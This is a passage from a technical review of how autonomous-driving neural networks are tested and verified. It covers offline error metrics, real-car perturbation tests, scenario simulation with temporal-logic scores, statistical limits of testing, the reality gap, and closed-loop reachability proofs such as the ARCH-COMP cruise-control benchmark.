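where Lₜ,ᵢ is an ordinary error on image *i*, such as the absolute or squared error, γ sets how strongly uncertainty counts, and the βₜ are the weights of the different errors.

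Suppose two networks have the same average error of one degree over 100 images. The first is one degree off on every image. The second is half a degree off on 95 images and 10.5 degrees off on the other five, which show a pedestrian stepping into the road. If the uncertainty is 10 on those five images and 1 on the rest, and γ = 1, the weighted absolute error is 1.45 for the first network and 5.73 for the second.

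The new metric's correlation with driving scores was 0.69, or 0.80 when the team estimated uncertainty from several networks instead of switching off units in one. Even a correlation of 0.80 leaves about a third of the variation in driving scores unexplained. The metric's advantage may also be smaller than it appears. Aich and colleagues optimised the weights βₜ, and if they used the same 82 variants to do so, the metric would probably do worse on new networks. Many variants also drove worse because some of their units were switched off, and the metric measures uncertainty by switching off units too, although the team regards the two uses as independent.

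Two trials with small vehicles gave mixed support for the uncertainty-weighted error as a predictor of driving. Indoors, on a level floor with constant lighting, a robot had to respond to traffic lights and to mechanical toys crossing its path. The weighted error had the highest correlation with every measure of driving. Outdoors, a radio-controlled car drove across an uneven pedestrian plaza with five turns and three people crossing. The weighted error still best predicted completed routes, but the plain average error in steering and throttle better predicted the driving score. Neither vehicle is a good substitute for a full-size car in traffic, and the team leaves tests with one to future work.

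### Seventy-two disturbances on a full-size car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a full-size car, a Volkswagen Passat, on a public street. The street is 450 metres long and has three curves, no lane markings, and parked cars that partly block the lane. The researchers tested two driving systems. One was a steering network similar to PilotNet. The other was a modular stack that detects obstacles by grouping nearby lidar points, without a neural network, and then plans a path around the obstacles.

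The team collected 72 artificial disturbances, 31 for lidar and the rest for the camera, including noise, blur, rain, false colours and missing lidar points. They applied them in three stages:

- On a 128-second recording, they measured how far each disturbance moved the network's steering from its own output for the clean image. For lidar, they counted how many of the original detections remained and how far those had moved.
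- They replayed recorded data on the car's own computers to find out which disturbances ran fast enough for live use. One lidar snow model needed about 36 seconds per scan and had to be left out, along with several others.
- They fed the remaining disturbances into the live sensor data while the car drove at 20 km/h. They began with the strongest version of each and weakened it after every failure.

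They compared the first and last stages using Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which depends only on how the results rank. They also counted how many of the five worst offline cases were among the five worst on the road.

| Sensor | Offline measure | Measure on the road | ρ (95% interval) | Shared among the worst five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Mean squared steering change | Failure rate | 0.56 (0.46 to 0.64) | 0 |
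| Camera | Mean squared steering change | Steering jitter | 0.50 (0.25 to 0.71) | – |
| Camera | Largest steering change | Failure rate | 0.55 (0.44 to 0.64) | – |
| Camera | Largest steering change | Steering jitter | 0.48 (0.23 to 0.67) | 1 |
| Lidar | Lost detections | Failure rate | 0.40 (0.16 to 0.61) | 2 |
| Lidar | Position error | Failure rate | 0.19 (−0.06 to 0.43) | – |
| Lidar | Position error | Distance from the normal path | 0.17 (−0.15 to 0.44) | 1 |

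The zero in the first row exaggerates the mismatch. The team seems to have driven each combination of disturbance and strength only once, so each combination's failure rate is either 0 or 1. About three dozen camera cases therefore tie for worst, and choosing five of them is partly arbitrary. In fact, the four disturbances with the largest average offline effect, which include artificial snowflakes and false colours, all made the car fail at their higher strengths.

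Individual cases are better evidence that a change to the images can have a small effect offline but be dangerous on the road, or have a large effect offline and be harmless. High-pass filtering, which keeps the edges in an image and removes smooth shading, produced a mean squared steering change of 0.10. That corresponds to about 18 degrees at the steering wheel, which turns much further than the front wheels. On the road, the car hit an obstacle after completing 96% of the route. Artificial raindrops produced a mean squared change of 0.80, eight times as large, and at one point moved the steering wheel by more than half a turn, but the car completed the route even with the strongest version of the raindrops.

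The same network failed all three runs with real raindrops, covering 35% to 61% of the route. These runs used a longer route, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows why a safe drive with artificial rain is weak evidence of how a network will handle real rain. Training on the disturbances still helped. After the team retrained the network on disturbed images, it completed all 12 runs on wet ground, with mud or raindrops on the windscreen, or in glaring sun, whereas the original network had completed only one of 12.

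With the lidar stack, noise in isolated points left an average of 96% of the detections intact across its three strengths, but the car failed at every strength. Randomly thinning out the points removed about a quarter of the detections, and the car completed the route. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that parked vehicles sometimes disappeared from the detections for a few frames, which can prevent the planner from settling on a path. A count of lost detections doesn't distinguish ten scattered misses from ten in a row.

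All these results come from one car driving at low speed on one street, where the camera network had been trained. They show that offline rankings can be wrong on a real road, but the exact correlations may not hold elsewhere.

### Errors inside a modular stack

Researchers can also add errors to one module's output in a modular driving stack and watch what the car does. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *MoDitector*, using the Pylot stack in CARLA. Starting with 100 scenarios in which the car had driven normally, they disturbed one module at a time. For perception, they randomly shifted, enlarged or shrank the boxes around objects. For prediction and planning, they moved points on the forecast or planned paths. They repeated each experiment three times.

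Small errors rarely caused failures. With moderate noise of up to half a metre in the forecast paths, 17% of runs failed on average, and 20% failed in the worst repeat. Moderate noise of up to 0.2 metres in the planned path caused failures in 15% of runs, and moderate noise in perception caused failures in no more than 9% of runs in any repeat. Only extreme noise did more damage, with forecast errors of up to one metre causing failures in 45% of runs.

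Wang and colleagues conclude that testing modules separately is an inefficient way to find system failures. A 17% yield is indeed low for a tester who wants to find collisions, but it is very high as a safety figure because the car had previously driven all these scenarios without trouble. Errors that were always in the same direction might also cause more failures than random ones.

Collisions are often hard to blame on a single module. Two existing search tools found 363 failures in Pylot, but 237 of them could not be attributed to one module, typically because several had made errors. MoDitector instead searches for collisions that one chosen module causes while the others work correctly. It judges each module by the information that module received. For example, it counts a planning error only if the planned path hits an object at the position reported by the earlier modules, even if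 the real object is elsewhere. MoDitector found about 217 such collisions, compared with 79 for the best existing tool.

In *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied cars that share sensor data with each other and with roadside equipment. They report that more perception errors may lead to more driving violations, so better offline results are useful even though they don't guarantee safe driving.

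### From sampled errors to certificates

Most of these offline measures are averages over recorded images, whereas a certificate proves a limit on the output for every image in a set. One large error in a turn barely changes an average, but it would prevent a proof that the steering angle is right for every image from that turn. The weak correlations between average errors and driving therefore don't show that certificates would predict driving just as badly.

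The experiment on the Passat is closer to verification. Its camera measure is the difference between the outputs for a disturbed image and the original, which is the quantity that local robustness bounds. The largest difference that Lambertenghi and colleagues found is a lower bound on the worst case, while a certificate would give an upper bound. The largest steering change predicted failures no better than the mean squared change did, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.56 respectively. This suggests that the worst case is not enough to predict driving, but the evidence is only indirect. A few thousand images can easily miss the worst case, and most of the disturbances were far larger than the pixel changes for which verifiers can produce proofs.

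The choice of images probably matters as much for certificates as for tests. Codevilla and colleagues found that adding images from side cameras raised the correlation between offline results and driving from 0.39 to 0.77. A developer with time for only 1,000 proofs might therefore learn more from images taken when the car is off-centre or pointing towards the verge than from images of careful driving.

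Proofs of properties derived from the car's motion, like those of Teuber and colleagues, don't depend on a correlation between offline results and driving. Local robustness doesn't imply safety, so it would help to know whether networks with more robustness certificates drive better. None of these experiments measured certified robustness. A researcher could take several dozen networks, calculate the share of recorded images on which each is certified at a fixed radius, and then test how well each one drives.

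The answer would depend heavily on which networks the researcher chose. A network that always steers straight ahead would get a certificate for every image, even though it would leave the road at the first bend. Training for tight bounds usually lowers accuracy, so among networks trained this way, those with more certificates could even drive worse. Ordinary driving networks might have almost no certificates at a useful radius, which would leave nothing to correlate with driving. A fair study would need to compare networks with similar accuracy but different numbers of certificates.

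Ghalan and colleagues compared verification results with simulated laps, but they tested only small networks on two kinds of road. That is enough to find individual cases where verification and simulation disagree, but not to estimate the correlation between them.

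## What can simulation of the whole vehicle show, and where does it stop?

Offline results only loosely predict how a vehicle will drive, so developers also have to test the whole vehicle, which they do mostly in simulators. But each simulated drive covers only one sequence of events, and the simulated road is only a model of a real one.

### From a scenario to a verdict

To test how a car responds to a cyclist who swings out to pass a parked van, a developer first writes a scenario with a range for each parameter, such as the cyclist's speed (3 to 7 metres per second) and the gap between her and the car when she moves out (10 to 40 metres). Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, call this a logical scenario. Choosing one value for every parameter produces a concrete scenario, which is a single test.

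The simulator places the car, the cyclist and the van on a digital map and runs the driving stack in closed loop. It feeds the stack simulated camera and lidar data, moves the car according to the stack's commands, and moves the cyclist as the scenario prescribes. When the scenario ends, a program called a monitor checks the recorded positions and speeds against a requirement and returns pass or fail.

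### A number for how close the car came

If nearly every run passes, the verdicts give a search little to go on. Testers therefore often write requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time, because a program can turn such a statement into a score. The requirement that the distance *d* between the car and the cyclist always exceeds 2 metres is

G(d > 2),

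where G stands for "globally", meaning at every moment of the run. Its score, called the robustness value, is the smallest margin during the run:

ρ = min over *t* of (d(t) − 2).

A positive ρ means that the run met the requirement, and a negative one means that it did not. (Despite the name, this has nothing to do with the local robustness of a network.) Suppose three runs differ only in the gap when the cyclist moves out:

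| Gap when she moves out | Distance after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds | ρ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 22, 14, 9.0, 7.5 m | 5.5 | Pass |
| 20 m | 13, 7.0, 3.1, 4.0 m | 1.1 | Pass |
| 15 m | 8.5, 3.2, 1.4, 2.6 m | −0.6 | Fail |

The first two runs have the same verdict, but ρ drops from 5.5 to 1.1. A search that minimises ρ would therefore try a smaller gap next, and in this example it would find the violation.

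A car that never sets off also satisfies G(d > 2), so testers usually add a requirement that it eventually reaches its destination. The score for "eventually" is the largest margin during the run instead of the smallest. When two requirements are joined by "and", the combined score is the smaller of the two. If one score is in metres and the other in kilometres per hour, testers have to decide how to scale them before comparing them.

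The choice of score affects which failures a search finds. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote scores for 19 driving rules in *ScenicRules* and had to adjust several. The area of the car outside the drivable surface stops growing once the whole car has left the road, so they added a term for the car's distance from the road. For clearance to other vehicles, scoring only the worst moment ranks a car that is often slightly too close as better than one that is much too close once. Adding up all the violations can reverse that ranking.

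Rules can also conflict. When a scooter rider fell in front of a Waymo car, the car swerved and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. Chang and colleagues handle such cases by ranking the rules and giving each a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. In an example with four rules, the rule against collisions has a weight of 8 and the others have weights of 4, 1 and 1, so a collision counts for more than breaking all the other rules together.

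### Writing scenarios as programs

*Scenic* (2020) introduced a programming language for describing scenarios. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes and over the behaviour of the road users in them. The programmer can add constraints that every scene must satisfy, and others that need to hold only with a certain probability. In one program by Chang and colleagues, the computer picks any four-way intersection on the map, sends one car straight across it, and gives a second car a target speed between 7 and 10 metres per second. Each run of the program produces a different concrete scenario.

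*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents VerifAI, a toolkit that searches such scenarios for failures. The toolkit picks parameter values, sends them to a simulator, scores the resulting drive, and stores the failures in a table so that engineers can look for patterns. Some of its search methods, such as random sampling, ignore earlier results, while others, such as Bayesian optimisation, use earlier scores to choose the next values.

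In one example, a car had to change lanes to get around a broken-down car and some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the lane change was supposed to begin 15 metres from them. VerifAI varied the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the speed and reaction time of the tested car. The tests showed that the network failed to detect the cones when the broken-down car behind them was orange. The tested car then changed lanes too late and crashed. A search over small pixel changes would probably have missed this failure.

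Many researchers use genetic algorithms for the search. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) applied one to lane-keeping networks in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*. They began with 20 random roads, each defined by the angles and lengths of its segments, and recorded how far the car strayed from the centre of the lane on each. The algorithm favoured the roads on which the car did worst. It made new roads by swapping the ends of two roads, or by changing the angle or length of a segment, and repeated the process until the time ran out.

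Runs without a collision can also help find failures. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, search such runs for near misses. Their tool, Foresee, reruns the seconds around each near miss with a small change, such as a different model of car or a different steering angle for the nearest vehicle. It found 129% more failures than a version that picked moments at random, and found them about 2.5 times as fast.

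### Looking for likely failures

A search that only minimises ρ may return an implausible failure, such as a pedestrian who sprints into the side of the car. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a method that looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher reward, and it needs no information about how the tested system works inside.

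In the pedestrian-crossing example in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), the program controls the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of their positions and speeds. It loses reward for unlikely actions and for ending a run with the car far from a pedestrian. To see why the first penalty matters, suppose the accelerations are independent and normally distributed. One collision requires an acceleration four standard deviations from the mean in one time step, while another requires accelerations one standard deviation from the mean in each of three steps. The second is about 665 times as likely (e^(8 − 1.5)), so engineers should probably fix it first.

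*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that reinforcement learning with deep neural networks found higher-probability failures than an older tree-search method, and did so more efficiently. These probabilities are only as realistic as the assumed distribution of pedestrian behaviour. Even the most likely failure is one of many, so its probability is not the car's overall failure rate.

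### From the simulator to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested whether failures found in simulation also occur on a real road. They used a full-size Lincoln running Apollo 3.5, an open-source modular driving stack, and built a detailed digital copy of a test track in California. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The Scenic program varied how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far she walks before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and how long she hesitates (1 to 3 seconds). The requirement, G(d > 2.5 m), was that the centres of the car and the pedestrian always stay more than 2.5 metres apart.

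VerifAI ran 1,294 simulated tests, and 2% of them violated the requirement. The team chose seven tests to repeat on the track, where a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road:

| Result in simulation | Tests | Runs on the track | Violations on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

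Simulation was clearly good at finding tests worth running on the track. This is valuable because setting up the equipment alone took eight people half a day. The evidence that a safe simulation predicts a safe drive is weaker. Of the 15 track runs that simulation predicted would be safe, 14 were, but with so few runs, the true violation rate for such tests could be as high as 28%. One "clearly safe" test had a minimum distance of 5.45 metres in simulation but only 2.79 metres in one of its track runs.

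The score was also an imperfect measure of danger. The minimum distance was 2.06 metres in the only run in which the car hit the dummy, but it was smaller, 1.94 and 1.58 metres, in two runs without a collision. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre and its side is only 0.95 metres from it, so the same distance can mean a collision in front of the car or a gap of a metre beside it.

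Fremont and colleagues replayed the recorded data to find the likely causes of the six violations. They attribute the collision to perception, because Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, Apollo wrongly predicted that she would walk around the car. In the other four runs, the planner kept switching between yielding to her and going ahead. Even a complete proof that the detector works correctly would therefore have addressed only one of the six violations.

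The team also fed the actual timings of four track runs back into the simulator and compared the paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst mismatch in position or timing between two drives. If this mismatch has a known limit, engineers can transfer a guarantee from simulation to the road by adding a corresponding safety margin. The measured mismatch was about 5 to 11 metres or seconds, far too large for a requirement of 2.5 metres. Repeating the same simulation also produced different drives, with average mismatches of 1.1 to 3.7. The simulator is deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator.

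### What a series of passed tests proves

The 2% failure rate in those simulations is not an estimate of the share of real pedestrians the car would hit or nearly hit, because the team chose the parameter ranges and nobody knows how often real pedestrians behave that way. To estimate a failure rate for the road, testers have to draw scenarios at random from the conditions in which people will use the car.

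Let θ be the probability that the car fails in a scenario drawn this way. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on θ is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a car completes 3,000 randomly drawn left turns across traffic without a failure, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A robotaxi that makes 50 such turns a day could still fail as often as once every 20 days. To show that it fails in fewer than one turn in a million, the developer would need about three million turns without a failure. For whole journeys, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, cite an estimate that it would take more than 11 billion miles to demonstrate an autonomous vehicle's safety statistically.

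The bound also assumes that θ stays the same throughout the tests, but any software update may change it. It further assumes that the tests are independent, and a thousand variations of one left turn are not independent draws from all left turns.

Tests drawn from a different distribution can still contribute to an estimate if testers know how common each situation is. Zhao and colleagues divide the driving conditions into logical scenarios and write

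θ = Σ θᵢ Opᵢ,

where θᵢ is the failure rate in scenario *i* and Opᵢ its share of real driving. If hesitating pedestrians made up one in 10,000 of all scenarios, and behaved as in the Scenic program, a failure rate of 2% would contribute only two in a million to θ. The shares are hard to estimate, and they change as cities build new roads.

Random tests and targeted tests are also good at finding different faults. Suppose, in the model of Zhao and colleagues, that a developer can run 10,000 tests and either draws them at random or divides them equally among 100 logical scenarios. One fault occurs in half of all cases of a scenario that makes up 0.01% of driving. Random testing has a 61% chance of missing it, while 100 tests of that scenario are practically certain to find it. A second fault occurs in 0.1% of cases of a scenario that makes up half of all driving, so it causes ten times as many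 failures on the road. Random testing has only a 0.7% chance of missing this fault, but 100 targeted tests have a 90% chance of missing it.

### Passing hard tests and failing easy ones

Many testers focus on the most difficult scenarios, assuming that a car that passes them will also pass easier ones. Li and colleagues checked this assumption on eight driving systems, four modular and four end-to-end. They simulated merges, lane changes and crossings in which another car had priority, and varied that car's distance and the free space beyond the junction. A larger distance and more free space make a test strictly easier, because every manoeuvre that was safe before is still safe.

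All four end-to-end systems sometimes passed a test and then failed an easier one. These failures made up 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests in the scenario types where they occurred. Among the modular systems, only Apollo had such failures, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. A search that discards easy scenarios once the car has passed the hard ones would miss these failures.

Irrelevant changes also affected the driving. One end-to-end system, LMDrive, merged safely ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When the team added a second car behind the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the second car did not affect the safety of the merge.

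Critical-scenario searches can also produce crashes that no driver could have avoided. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 192 crashes found by the tool AV-Fuzzer, in which 151 were attributed to the other vehicles. Another tool, DoppelTest, found 52 crashes, but only four were distinct. A raw count of failures is therefore a poor measure of a driving stack until someone has worked out which vehicle caused each crash and removed the duplicates.

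A passed test can be just as uninformative. Suppose two cars approach a merge at the same constant speed and can collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same time. If their distances from that point differ by more than 10 metres, the tested car passes even if it ignores the other car.

### Disagreement between simulators

A failure caused by a real fault in the driving stack should occur in any good simulator. Sorokin and colleagues tested this with three lane-keeping networks and three simulators, BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. On one 70-metre road with three curves, the same network kept the car in its lane in Udacity but let it leave the lane in the other two. On average, only 47% of the failures found with one simulator also occurred in both of the others, where the team counted a failure only if the car failed in all five repeats.

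When the search looked for roads on which the car failed in two simulators, 70% of the failures also occurred in the third. Part of this improvement follows from the method, because the search kept only failures that had already occurred in two simulators. The rate also varied widely. With BeamNG and Donkey together, 99% of one network's failures also occurred in the third simulator, but only 25% of another's did.

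Agreement between simulators makes it less likely that a failure comes from a bug in one of them. It is weaker evidence that the failure would also happen on real roads, because simulators can share simplifications. Udacity and Donkey, for example, both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body. Discarding every failure that occurs in only one simulator is also risky, since that simulator may be modeling the relevant effect correctly when the others are not.

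### The reality gap

The difference between simulated and real driving is called the reality gap. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured it with a small-scale car on indoor tracks and a digital copy of both. They tested an end-to-end network that used a camera and a modular stack that used lidar. Besides pure simulation and real driving, they tried two mixtures. In one, the real car drove while its driving system received simulated sensor data. In the other, it received real sensor data with simulated objects added. These are the numbers of failed runs:

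| System and track | Real car | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, simulated objects in real sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles on straight sections | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, obstacles in and just after a turn | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacles in and just after a turn | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
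| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |

Simulation produced five false alarms for the end-to-end network on the harder track. It missed every failure of the modular stack on that track and every failure of the end-to-end network in the unfamiliar room. For the harder track, a developer who relied on simulation would have rejected the end-to-end network, which worked, and accepted the modular stack, which failed half the time.

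The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. With the same throttle commands it travelled 30% further, and the radius of its left turns was 45% smaller. But sensor data seem to have caused most of the wrong verdicts. Putting the real car in the loop corrected the motion but not the five false alarms, whereas using real sensor data corrected all the mismatches in the table. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the modular planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs.

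The reality gap is probably larger for a toy-sized car with a simple simulator than for a developer's own vehicle and simulator. But the track tests with the Lincoln also produced one dangerous drive that simulation had rated safe, so the problem is not limited to small cars.

### Simulators learned from recordings

Most of the simulators described so far render their images from three-dimensional models that people built. Developers can instead train a neural network on recorded drives to generate the sensor data. A network that also predicts how the scene will change in response to the car's actions is often called a world model. Unlike NVIDIA's 2016 simulator, which could only warp recorded video, a learned simulator can generate views no camera recorded, change the weather, and add pedestrians.

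More realistic sensor data should help, because they corrected many wrong verdicts on the small car. However, a learned simulator is least reliable where it has little training data, and ordinary recordings contain few skids, near misses or collisions. It might generate a convincing picture of a wet road and still let the car brake as if the road were dry. To validate the simulator, developers therefore need to check more than the realism of its images. They also need to check that the driving stack responds to generated images as it does to real ones, and that matched drives end the same way in the simulator and on a track.

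Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check that works for any simulator. The developer compares the failure rates in simulation and on the road, and accepts the simulator only if they probably differ by less than a chosen tolerance. In the paper's invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). With a tolerance of two percentage points, the calculated probability of agreement is about 83%, below the required 95%, so the developer has to run more simulations or improve the simulator.

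The check becomes much weaker when failures are rare. If a car fails once in a million scenarios, 500 real scenarios will almost certainly contain no failure, and a simulator that never produces a failure will match them perfectly. The failure rates in simulation and on the road can also be similar even when the failures themselves are completely different. The tolerance also limits what simulation can prove. With 10,000 failure-free simulated scenarios, the upper bound on the failure rate in the simulator is 0.03%. But if the developer knows only that the simulator and the road agree to within two percentage points, the failure rate on the road could still be about 2%, however many more simulations the car passes.

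## Can the closed loop itself be proved safe?

The closed loop can be proved safe for some simple systems. If a network receives a few measured quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead and the speeds of both cars, a program can combine the network with equations of motion and prove that no drive beginning in a given set of starting states ends in a collision. The proofs hold for the equations rather than the real car, and so far they cover only small networks in simple traffic.

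### Following a whole set of states

The usual method is reachability analysis. A state is a list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment, such as the position, speed and heading of each car. The program begins with a set of starting states and repeats three steps:

1. It computes bounds on the network's output for all states in the set, with interval propagation, CROWN or a similar method.
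2. It moves the set through the equations of motion for one control period, allowing every output within those bounds.
3. It encloses the result in a simple shape, such as a box, and checks whether the shape contains any unsafe state. If not, the shape becomes the set for the next period.

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, write the possible successors of a state **x** as

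next(**x**) = { **x** + (**F**(**x**) + **u**(**x**) + **ε**) δ : **ε** ∈ E },

where **F** describes how the vehicle moves by itself, **u** is the network, **ε** is a disturbance from a permitted set E, and δ is the length of the time step. The system is safe for T steps if none of the sets reached in that time contains an unsafe state. Because the computed sets are over-approximations, a set without unsafe states is a proof, but a set with one may be a false alarm.

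The analysis has to cover the network and the vehicle's motion together. In *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues studied a driving game in which a network steers a vehicle across a grid. When they assumed the network could return any output, they could not prove that the vehicle avoids crashes, however precisely they analysed the rest of the program. They could prove it for most starting squares once they passed the vehicle's possible positions to a network verifier and used the resulting bounds on the network's output in the program analysis.

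### Why the sets grow

Suppose a car is *y* metres to the left of the centre of its lane, and twice a second a small network sets its sideways speed to

u = ReLU(−y) − ReLU(y),

which always equals −y. After half a second the offset is y + 0.5u = 0.5y, so it halves at every step. If the car starts within 1 metre of the centre, it is within about 3 centimetres after five steps.

Interval arithmetic gives a very different answer. For offsets from −1 to 1, the network's output lies between −1 and 1, so the new offset lies between −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. This calculation combines a car on the far left with a command to move further left, which the network never outputs there. The bounds grow by half at every step and reach ±7.6 metres after five.

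CROWN's straight lines preserve the connection between the offset y and the command u. With a slope of ½ for the lower lines, u lies between −y − 0.5 and −y + 0.5. The new offset is therefore within 0.25 metres of 0.5y, and the computed range shrinks by a quarter at each step instead of growing.

Splitting the starting set also helps. If the program divides the two metres into ten pieces and follows each one separately, interval arithmetic still widens each piece by half at every step, but each piece starts out much narrower. With straight lines, two pieces are enough for an exact answer, because neither ReLU switches between active and inactive within a piece.

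| Method | Largest computed offset after one step | After five steps |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.50 m | 0.03 m |
| Intervals | 1.50 m | 7.59 m |
| Intervals, ten pieces | 0.60 m | 0.79 m |
| Straight lines | 0.75 m | 0.24 m |
| Straight lines, two pieces | 0.50 m | 0.03 m |

Systems with several state variables have another source of error. If the motion turns a square set of states by 45 degrees, an upright box around it has sides 41% longer, and the extra corners contain states that the vehicle cannot reach. The next step starts from the whole box, including those corners, and encloses the result in a still larger box. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) identifies this "wrapping effect" as the reason errors built up rapidly in tools that simply chained the two analyses. Splitting reduces the effect, but the amount of computation grows quickly, since ten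 pieces for each of six variables make a million combinations.

A program can also work backwards from the collisions, as Bak and Tran did for the aircraft networks. This is harder because the program has to find every state for which the network's output might lead to a collision. Akinwande and colleagues combine forward and backward analysis and report better results than earlier methods achieved.

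### A lead car that brakes

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that verify controlled physical systems. One of its categories covers systems controlled by neural networks, and its best-known driving problem is adaptive cruise control. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe two cars that obey the same equations:

x′ = v, v′ = a, a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v².

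Here *x* is a car's position, *v* its speed, *a* its acceleration and *c* the acceleration its controller commands. The actual acceleration lags the command by about half a second, and the last term represents air drag. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets *c* for the following car every 0.1 seconds. Its inputs are the set speed of 30 metres per second, the desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed.

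The lead car starts at a position between 90 and 110 metres with a speed of 32 to 32.2 metres per second. The following car starts between 10 and 11 metres with a speed of 30 to 30.2. Neither is accelerating at first. The lead car's controller then requests −2 metres per second squared, and for the next five seconds the distance must satisfy

D ≥ 10 + 1.4 v,

where *v* is the speed of the following car. At 30 metres per second, the required distance is 52 metres.

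All four tools in the 2026 competition proved this. immrax took 0.12 seconds, JuliaReach 0.49, CROWN-Reach 2.9 and CORA 3.2. However, immrax analysed a slightly different system, in which the network reacts continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds. This difference can change the result. On a pendulum benchmark, the other three tools proved that the requirement held, but immrax found a violation in the continuous version.

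The cruise-control requirement is also easy to meet. Even from the worst starting state, a following car that requested no acceleration would still be about 68 metres behind the lead car after five seconds. To break the rule in that time, the network would have to request a steady acceleration of about 0.9 metres per second squared. The proof therefore rules out a network that speeds up at the wrong time, but it doesn't show that the network ever brakes. The car that requested no acceleration would break the rule just under two seconds after the period the proof covers, and would hit the lead car about ten seconds after the start.

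### Where the tools fail

The next table compares cruise control with some harder benchmarks from the same competition. A dash means the report gives no result for that tool.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.1 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | – | Not proved |
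| Same robot, trained on sets of states | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust network | Unknown | Proved, 67 s | – | Proved, 825 s |
| Quadrotor | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | – | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | – | – | Unknown |

Many of the proofs depended on splitting the set of starting states into smaller pieces. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 pieces for the quadrotor. For the robot, it needed 640 pieces with the ordinary network but only 25 with the network of the same size trained on whole sets of states. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only after its users reduced each starting range to a hundredth of its width.

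Simulations of the docking spacecraft look stable, but CORA's computed set grows out of control. Sasaki and colleagues blame the requirement, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, so the permitted states don't form a simple box. The starting set is also very close to the limit. At its nearest corner, the fastest permitted start is 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403. Frequent control updates add to the difficulty. A cart that balances a pole updates its controls 50 times a second for ten seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps, compared with 50 in the cruise-control problem. CORA could prove the cart benchmark only for starting ranges 40% as wide as the original ones.

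None of the networks in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or more than twelve inputs. Verifiers can handle much larger networks when they check the network alone, so a large part of the difficulty comes from the network's repeated interaction with the motion it controls.

### Proofs without a time limit

A proof that covers five seconds of driving is of little use for a two-hour journey. Extending it step by step works poorly because the computed sets of possible states keep growing. Teuber and colleagues instead look for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every permitted decision preserves. If the invariant rules out collisions, the car is safe for as long as it drives.

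For cruise control, let *p* be the gap to the car ahead, *w* the speed at which the gap is closing, and *B* the strongest available braking. Full braking brings the closing speed down to zero over a distance of w²/(2B), so the invariant is

p > 0 and p ≥ w²/(2B).

The network makes a new decision at least every *T* seconds. If it chooses an acceleration *a*, the gap after *T* seconds is p − wT − ½aT² and the closing speed is w + aT. The car can still stop in time if

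p − wT − ½aT² > (w + aT)²/(2B).

Another condition covers the case where the gap stops closing before the next decision. Full braking is always permitted, so the car always has a safe choice.

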